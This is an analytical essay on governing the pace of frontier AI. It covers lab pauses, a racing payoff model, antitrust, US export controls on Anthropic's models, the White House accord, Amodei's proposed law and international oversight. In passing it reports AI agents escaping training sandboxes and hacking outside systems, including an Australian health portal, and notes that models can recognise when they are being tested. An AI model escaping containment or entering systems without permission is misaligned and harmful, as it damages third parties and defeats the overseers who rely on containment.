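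Competition for researchers probably works best at spreading safety practices when the recruits help a company more than the practices hinder it. A rival might publish a risk report to attract a good researcher, but it is much less likely to give up three months of its lead.

Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that other companies then copy the speed along with the safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate for superintelligence, so he thinks spreading them doesn't justify the added speed. Neither view can be tested directly, because no one can observe how the last six years would have gone without Anthropic.

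In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown and gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably, and that summer AI agents from several companies had attacked or entered outside computer systems without permission.

In 2023, he thought a slowdown made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers spend it on alignment.

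Amodei still rejects a halt, which he thinks would be infeasible and harmful. He believes that companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That decision would depend on people inside the company changing their minds about a belief they have built their careers on.

Anthropic has acted without waiting for a law. It has given outside evaluators employee-like access. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused general release of new frontier models so that safety and security can keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes an experimental rule under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model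 by at least six weeks, from November to January.

### How much time restraint has bought

OpenAI has stopped work too. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October after another agent escaped. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says frontier training now runs without live internet access.

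These pauses show that a company can halt expensive work without being ordered to. But OpenAI acted after its containment had failed, and it paused again about a month later because the changes it made in August hadn't prevented another escape.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says Anthropic delayed to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The delay didn't follow an incident. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

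*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project in which the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six weeks, so they can start the training run with better methods than they would have had in November.

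In the same model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect, because it applies again to each new AI model and stops the newest one from speeding up work on the next. If Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei recommends a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which in the model would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

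Anthropic's six-week delay could hurt its business and still do little for anyone else. If a rival takes the lead during the delay, the public gets similar AI at about the same time from a company that didn't wait.

### When each company waits for the other

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that in September Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. In October, according to Huxiu, he told employees that OpenAI couldn't give up its competitive edge while it waited for everyone to agree. A simple model shows how a company can sincerely want to slow down and still decide to race.

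Suppose two equal companies share profits of 100. If they move at the same speed, each earns 50. If only one slows down, it earns 20 and its rival earns 80. The chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent if both slow down, 8 percent if one does and 10 percent if neither does. Each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000. If both slow down, each can expect 50 − 0.02 × 1,000, or 30.

| | B slows | B races |
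|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A 30, B 30 | A −60, B 0 |
| **A races** | A 0, B −50 − 10 = −60 | A −50, B −50 |

If company B slows down, company A does better by slowing too, because its payoff is 30 instead of 0. If B races, A does better by racing, with a payoff of −50 instead of −60. Each company slows only if it expects the other to. Both would prefer to slow down together, but they can get stuck racing because neither trusts the other.

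The result depends on how large a loss a company considers a catastrophe to be. Racing always raises its profit by 30. It also raises the risk of catastrophe by 6 percentage points if the rival is slowing down, and by 2 points if the rival is racing. A company that counts a catastrophe as a loss of less than 500 (30 ÷ 0.06) therefore always races, and one that counts it as more than 1,500 (30 ÷ 0.02) always slows down. Between those values, a company slows down only if its rival does.

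A company that thinks mainly about its own business could easily put its loss from a catastrophe below 500, since it can't lose more than everything it owns, while other people could lose far more. With a loss of 200, each company gets 46 if both slow down and 30 if both race. But either could get 64 by racing while the other slows, so both race.

A shared standard helps in different ways in these two cases. When each company counts the loss as 1,000, it mainly needs reassurance that the other will slow down. A should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 25 percent chance that B will. At a loss of 600, A needs to think that chance is more than 75 percent. At 200, reassurance doesn't help, because A would race even if it were sure that B would slow down. The standard then needs a penalty for racing of more than 18, the difference between 64 and 46.

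A shared safety standard is harder to maintain when more companies have to keep to it. If five rivals each have an independent 90 percent chance of keeping to the standard, the chance that all five do is only 59 percent. This calculation leaves out some things that help, such as that companies deal with each other for years and can respond to a rival that cheats. But they can respond only if they find out about the cheating, and research inside another company is hard to see.

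Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a more hopeful view than the model implies. He expects voluntary slowdowns "to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI*). Three slowdowns at two companies since August lend his view some support, but none lasted long enough to test what a company does when it is clearly losing.

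### Competition law

An agreement that solved this problem might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to hold back better products looks a lot like such an agreement. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case and agreed not to do it again.

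Good intentions aren't necessarily a defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument, because a group of competitors can't excuse restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

A company can still delay its own model, as Anthropic did. Companies that share safety tests or accident reports take much less legal risk than those that agree on a ceiling or a launch date. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, but a favourable answer describes only the department's present intentions and doesn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful coordination is "legally challenging" and will need government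 support.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors for good reasons. Two leading companies that agreed to train less often could save billions of dollars while their customers went on paying the same prices. A ceiling could also protect them from a newcomer with better methods. Congress could exempt safety agreements, but the government would have to check that each agreement was really about safety.

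### What employees can do

A company's own staff are often the best placed to notice a bad decision. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter. Constantin counts it among the earlier calls that OpenAI's proposal built on. Skilled researchers are scarce, so executives have to take such a letter seriously.

In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied, reasonably, that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Outsiders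 couldn't misuse an unreleased model, but the company could still use it to build the next one, with fewer people watching.

Employees can warn, refuse to work or resign, but they can't veto a training run. Those who own shares lose money if a warning hurts the company. An Anthropic policy protects staff who report breaches of the company's framework, but it doesn't help an employee who thinks the company is following a framework that is too weak.

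### The conflict of interest

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, thinks that Amodei believes what he writes and is right about the danger of a commercial race (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). But Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf observes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, since they would make rivals adopt tests that it already runs, and that the company can revise its promises when they get in the way.

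Karpf is also sceptical of outside evaluators who depend on a company's permission. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can fine the bank. Karpf thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. Andersen was supposed to be independent, but Enron was one of its biggest clients.

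Some of this is weaker evidence than Karpf suggests. Any company will tend to recommend rules that it already follows, and a rule can be good for the public as well as for Anthropic. The training delay and the pause in releases came after his article, and both put Anthropic at some disadvantage, though it had already sold its shares by then.

The sale made the conflict larger. Investors valued Anthropic at well over a trillion dollars when trading began on 19 November, so a delay that cut its value by 5 percent would cost shareholders more than $50 billion. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh the public interest alongside profit. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong, so people who own no shares cannot, even if their lives are at stake.

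Just before its initial public offering, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its safety framework, as Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times. The company was following its own rules, but its critics thought those rules allowed far too much. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute condemned it for racing towards AI that can build itself.

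Companies have two advantages over any outside body. They know their models best, because their staff watch the training, read the internal test results and understand unpublished methods. They can also act fastest. OpenAI could stop its September training itself, while a regulator would first have had to learn of the escape and establish its power to intervene.

Both advantages are good reasons to let companies stop their own work at any time, but weaker reasons to let a company decide alone to go ahead. Starting a training run is rarely urgent, and the company can explain what it knows to someone with less to gain from going ahead. Lifland expects government decisions about blocking models to involve "many huge problems", but still prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work for the public.

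### The Asilomar precedent

Scientists have restrained themselves successfully before. In July 1974 eleven American researchers, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on their conclusions, and later relaxed them as the experiments proved safer than many had feared.

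This is close to what OpenAI wants, which is a pause followed by conditions that loosen as people learn more. Anthropic modelled its original safety levels on the containment levels biologists use.

But the biologists had much less to lose than AI companies do. Most worked at universities, and they might lose a publication or a prize by waiting a few months. The biotechnology industry barely existed, and Genentech, one of its first companies, opened the year after the conference. The government also paid for much of the research, so the National Institutes of Health could withdraw grants from anyone who ignored the guidelines. The guidelines didn't bind private companies, which followed them voluntarily. An AI company that pays for its own training has no grants for the government to withdraw.

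The scientists at Asilomar also focused on laboratory safety and mostly set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering genes. Some people who lived near the laboratories weren't satisfied. In 1976, when Harvard planned a new laboratory for DNA research, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments. It appointed a board of residents, including a nurse and an engineer, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. The board recommended letting the work go ahead, with stricter precautions than the national guidelines required.

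## Letting national governments decide

Unlike the scientists at Asilomar, the Cambridge council could make people obey rules they disagreed with. In 1977 it turned the residents' advice into a city ordinance that covered everyone doing such research there, including private companies. National governments have the same power on a much larger scale, and Amodei wants them to use it on companies like his own. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports his reasoning that even if nearly every frontier company is careful, one that defects can put the public at risk.

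### What the laws can stop

A government can require a company to disclose what it is doing, go through tests before a release, or get a licence, or it can ban the activity. Each step is stricter than the last. Most rules now in force apply when a company releases a model, and very few could stop it from building one.

| Tool | Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
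| Disclosure | California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Nothing directly |
| Disclosure | New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Nothing directly |
| Testing | US Executive Order 14409 | Signed in June 2026, voluntary | Nothing directly |
| Testing | EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Release in the EU |
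| Testing | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US Senate) | Introduced in September 2025, not passed | Release |
| Licensing | China's 2023 rules on generative AI | In force, with a broader law planned | Release to the public in China |
| Ban | Bernie Sanders's bill (US Senate) | Announced in September 2026, not passed | Building |

California's SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and puts heavier duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These larger companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which few other laws cover. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is a millionth of the value of a trillion-dollar company. A developer could publish and follow a framework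 that accepts a high risk without violating SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's original bill would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul accepted left that out. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) lists both laws among those Anthropic supported, along with SB 315 in Illinois. Amodei had argued for disclosure first because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, but by June 2026 he thought they were clear enough for binding rules.

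Congress could still override the states, but two proposals to do so have not become law. Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) describes a White House plan from March for a federal law that would displace state rules on AI development. In June, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft that would set up a federal framework and displace some state laws, but only temporarily.

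The EU's AI Act requires more than disclosure. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can now run its own evaluations, fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and order a model off the market. But the Act exempts military systems and most research before a model goes on sale. If a company trained a dangerous model in California and used it only to build the next one, the Commission would have few grounds to act.

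China comes closest to licensing. Since 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering most chatbots to the public. The assessment mostly concerns political content and other forbidden output, and the rules exempt models not offered to the public. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If the law follows that wording, it would cover training too.

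US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed compulsory federal testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced model without taking part. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require independent audits and security tests, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Some lawmakers want much more. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, they demanded liability laws and a ban on superintelligence, Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reported. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

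### From voluntary review to export controls

The United States had no licensing law for AI in 2026, but its government twice decided who could use a new model.

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which was so good at finding flaws in software that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in Wall Street's chief executives to warn them. Trump planned to sign an order on AI oversight on 21 May, with technology executives present. He cancelled the event because he feared the order would get in the way of America's lead over China, then signed a version of it without ceremony on 2 June (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*).

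That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, chosen jointly by the developer and the government. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. It leaves out most of what worries people about superintelligence. For example, it wouldn't cover a model that could run an AI research programme by itself but was mediocre at hacking.

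Ten days later the government used a different power. The Commerce Department can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first publishing a rule. On 12 June, Anthropic received such a letter about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The licence requirement applied to any foreigner anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A company that can't check every user's nationality can comply only by cutting everyone off, and Anthropic disabled both models within hours.

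Officials gave more than one reason for the export controls. One told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused an earlier request to pause the release, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026). The letter, which Reuters obtained, cited the danger that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*). Better safeguards might resolve the concern about bypassing, but the concern about foreign intelligence could justify keeping any powerful model away from foreigners indefinitely.

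On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that government pressure had led it to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a group officials had vetted. Anthropic's models came back on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't clear what had changed officials' minds. If Anthropic had fixed something, other developers couldn't use the fix to work out what the government would want from them.

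### Is this licensing?

Think tanks that usually disagree about regulation reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order really set up an involuntary preapproval system, and cites Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework that followed "voluntary" in name only.

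Companies find it hard to refuse a request to delay a release when the official asking could send a letter that shuts the product down the same day. But an ordinary licensing system also gives applicants published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. In 2026, companies got the burden of licensing without these protections. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it an "almost vibes-based system" (quoted by PYMNTS).

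J. Benton Heath (2026) had warned of this in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* four days before the letter to Anthropic. He argued that the order rested on broad executive discretion and was meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Besides export law, the Institute for Law & AI considers the Defense Production Act, emergency economic powers and conditions on federal funding promising ways to act on frontier AI under existing law. A president who wanted to stop a release could therefore try several legal powers without asking Congress.

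Export controls are also badly suited to setting a safe limit, because they restrict who may have a model, not how capable it may become. Under the June letter, Anthropic could still train a more powerful successor, and its American staff could still use the withdrawn models for research. The letter hampered that work only because some of Anthropic's researchers are foreign.

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" and doesn't restrict open models after their release. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether participating companies may share their models with other governments. The Information reported in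 early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knows the test questions can train for them. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether the review applies to them. Deadlines and grounds for refusal could also be public, since none of this information would help anyone cheat.

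### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump announced an agreement with the industry. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence carries the signatures of Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

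1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts.

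The accord does not provide for a government supervisor or set a level of ability or risk at which work must stop. Companies would normally hire their own auditors, as Enron did.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If a company falsely told customers it had the controls, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to sue it for deception, but a company that openly abandoned them would face no penalty. Basu reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

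### The case for speed

The administration mainly argues that regulation would make the United States lose its lead. Its June order attributes the country's success to talent, innovation and a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House also warned that oversight of all new models would chill free speech. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes Trump's policy as a "try-first" approach, which lets people build and then deals with the harms that appear.

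That approach has served well for many technologies. Most of the first websites would never have opened if legislators had required proof that they were safe. Courts and later laws dealt with many of the frauds. The events of June also support part of the administration's case. Anthropic's customers lost two products overnight and did not know when they would return. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that restricting American models could slow innovation at home and help Chinese rivals sell theirs abroad.

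But trying first doesn't work for the worst risks, as Ball concedes. Self-policing also had a poor record by the time Trump endorsed it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that models had reached outside systems during tests. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking into other systems.

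### Amodei's five principles

In November Amodei proposed a law that would replace most of this self-policing. It has five parts.

1. A company would assess the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or starts using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside testers that they license, would test every frontier model for dangers including biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
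3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement. For example, a much more capable model might have to wait before it could help to build its successors.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The second principle is the biggest change. In June Amodei compared AI to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release. By November he also wanted it to be able to block training and internal use. That would close the gap in the EU's Act, and it matters more as companies use their best models to do AI research. He added that officials should follow a well-defined process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" like the one Anthropic had faced five months earlier.

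The fifth principle is the hardest to turn into law. A legislator would need a measure of progress that companies can't easily game, a maximum speed, and a way to divide the permitted progress among companies. Suppose the law let the frontier advance by ten points a year on some index. If one company used all ten in March, its rivals could catch up but not pass it until the next year. That would reward whoever moved first, so the rule might encourage the race it was meant to slow. Separate allowances for each company would avoid this, but they would protect today's leader, because nobody could overtake it by moving faster.

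Amodei himself concedes that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, and that a rule can then be a burden without making anyone safer. But if regulators wait until a technology's effects are obvious, it may be too late to manage them easily.

The immediate obstacle is political. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, says AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto would require many Republican votes, because it takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may be willing because they have seen the consequences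 of inaction. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have so far had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

### Force, speed and expertise

Governments are strongest on enforcement. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars withdrew its best products within hours of a single government letter, a result no standards body or outside auditor could have achieved.

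Governments act at very different speeds. The Commerce Department acted on Anthropic in an afternoon. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models more than five years later. Some decisions are quick partly because few people take part. Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the June action and that no such review was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. A legislature could debate the limit slowly and give an agency the power to apply it within days.

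Governments lack expertise, though money could partly fix that. The NSA's extensive knowledge of hacking doesn't qualify it to judge whether a model is hiding its intentions. Khan complained that the administration had dismissed the risks and so hadn't hired the experts it needed. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit people who understand frontier models, although the institute can't block a release. Even good testers depend on companies for access, and models can recognise when they are being tested.

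### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. In 1892 the president of an American railway wanted to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress had created five years earlier to regulate railways. His lawyer, Richard Olney, who became attorney general of the United States the next year, advised against it. Olney explained that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal".

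Strict rules can also benefit the companies they regulate. Suppose it costs $20 million to get a frontier model approved. That is about 0.03 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $60 billion, but 40 percent for a start-up that takes in $50 million. The large company could support the rule sincerely and still gain from it. SB 53 reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. That works only while dangerous models are too expensive for small companies to build, since a small company's model could be just as harmful.

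Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that people accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture when it argues for regulation. The events of 2026 don't fit the accusation very well, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all welcomed the June order and the government then restricted products from two of them. The September accord looks more like what Olney had in mind, because it gives the public the appearance of supervision while leaving the companies in charge.

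### When officials misuse the power

A government that can refuse permission can use that power against its critics. In September 1972, while The Washington Post was investigating Watergate, President Nixon told his aides that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" because it owned a television station and would have to renew the licence. Within months, groups that included Nixon's associates challenged the licences of two stations the Post owned in Florida. The Post kept both after a long and expensive legal fight.

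Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, saw the same danger in the June order. He called the NSA director's discretion a "dangerous precedent" that could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with. He named Anthropic, which was in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract and which received the letter ten days later.

The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove retaliation. Officials had a plausible security reason, they lifted the controls in less than three weeks, and they soon put pressure on OpenAI as well. But outsiders can't check the government's motive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government didn't publish the letter. A company that fears receiving another letter also has good reason not to complain.

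American courts might insist on better procedures. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They would still treat a restriction on releasing open models as a prior restraint, a rule that stops expression before it happens. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include procedural protections anyway.

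Those protections could make a safe limit harder to enforce. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that Maryland's film censors could delay a film only briefly, had to go to court promptly, and bore the burden of proof. Short deadlines and a quick hearing would have helped Anthropic in June. But if judges treated a model like a film, the government would have to show that the model was dangerous, and courts might strike down a law that made the company prove it was safe.

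### When the government wants the technology

Governments also want powerful AI for themselves. The NSA protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so when it finds a flaw in widely used software, it has reasons both to get the flaw fixed and to keep it secret for use in attacks. It once used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years without telling the company. Hackers then stole the tool it had built to exploit the flaw and put it online. Criminals and other states used the tool, including in the WannaCry attack, which shut down computers in British hospitals in May 2017.

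Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models the government will ask to see before anyone else outside the company does. The agency has a good reason to examine a model that excels at hacking, but it might also find such a model useful. It might then prefer to restrict the public's access while keeping its own, even where stopping development would be safer.

A dispute over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, shows the same mixture of motives. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research in the field and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause, but wrote that they had restricted access to the findings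 and were adding safeguards against the use of their models to develop new attacks.

The request may well have been sensible, since publishing a way to break common encryption could do enormous damage before anyone replaced that encryption. But a pause under the NSA's supervision would give a spy agency early knowledge of how to read other people's messages. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. The companies didn't announce the pause that the agency reportedly wanted, which shows the limits of a voluntary system.

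### Accountability and legitimacy

Voters can remove a government but not a company's board. How much control that gives them over AI depends on the institutions between them and the companies building it. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) graded six arrangements for governing AI, including the EU's AI Act, Britain's AI institute and companies' voluntary commitments. He asked six questions about each and rated the answers strong, adequate, strained or failing. The legitimacy question was whether the people subject to a decision get public reasons they could reasonably accept. The accountability question was whether an independent body can see what the governed party does, make it explain itself and impose consequences.

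The US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices that use AI were rated "strong" for accountability and "adequate" for legitimacy. Companies submit evidence that qualified outsiders can review, advisory committees meet in public, and the agency can recall a device. Software that helps American judges estimate whether a defendant will reoffend was rated "strained" on both. Its makers keep their methods secret, so defendants can't properly challenge a score that may affect their sentence. Across the six cases, legitimacy was strained more consistently than the power to correct or shut down a system.

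These are one person's ratings, as Rost stresses, and six cases can't establish a cause. The arrangements for the most capable AI may be weak because the AI is hard to understand, or because companies designed them to be voluntary. The medical example suggests that a government can regulate complicated technology and still explain its decisions publicly. But the FDA has had decades to develop its procedures, and by early 2025 it hadn't authorised any device that used generative AI.

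By the same standards, the handling of Anthropic in June was strong only on consequences. Kessler had to answer a congressional committee's questions, but only in July, after the controls had ended. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) that the June order created a useful framework and that its main fault was leaving participation voluntary. Compulsory participation would solve the problem of companies that refuse, but without published standards and a way to appeal, it would also make the secrecy more dangerous.

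Even the most accountable government answers mainly to its own citizens. When the Commerce Department decided that foreigners could not use Anthropic's models without a licence, the decision applied to people who couldn't vote the administration out.

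## Deciding between countries

Harm from AI already crosses borders. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

International law has a remedy for some harm that one country causes in another. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter in Trail, Canada, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. A tribunal ruled in 1941 that no country may let fumes from its territory cause serious damage in another, and Canada paid compensation. But compensation comes after the damage, so it would be useless if people lost control of superintelligence.

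### Why one country's limit may not hold

A government can stop its own companies from developing superintelligent AI, but their foreign rivals can carry on. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

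On those figures, a two-year American pause would hold back the world's most advanced AI for only about six months, and China would be in the lead when the pause ended. The delay might be longer, because Chinese companies have learned a lot from American models and would have fewer new ones to learn from.

Companies hesitate to slow down alone, which Scribner (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*. Countries face a similar choice, but no world government can fine the United States or China for breaking a shared rule, the way a government can fine a company. Countries that want a common limit have to create a body to enforce it or enforce it themselves.

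### An inspecting agency

In May 2023, OpenAI proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The authority would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether companies meet safety standards, and restrict how they release and secure their models. Companies would adopt some of these rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then make them compulsory.

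Smaller projects would be exempt. The authority would concentrate on risks to humanity's survival and let each country decide what AI may say. That restriction is sensible, because China and the United States are much more likely to agree about extinction risks than about political speech.

The proposed authority would be stronger than the IAEA, which can't close a reactor. The IAEA's main power is to find out what countries are doing, and it has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. When its board finds that a country has broken the rules, it can report this to the UN Security Council, where five countries, including the United States and China, have a veto.

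North Korea shows how little detection can achieve by itself. In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that the country's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. They asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused, and the agency reported the country to the UN Security Council. North Korea left the non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

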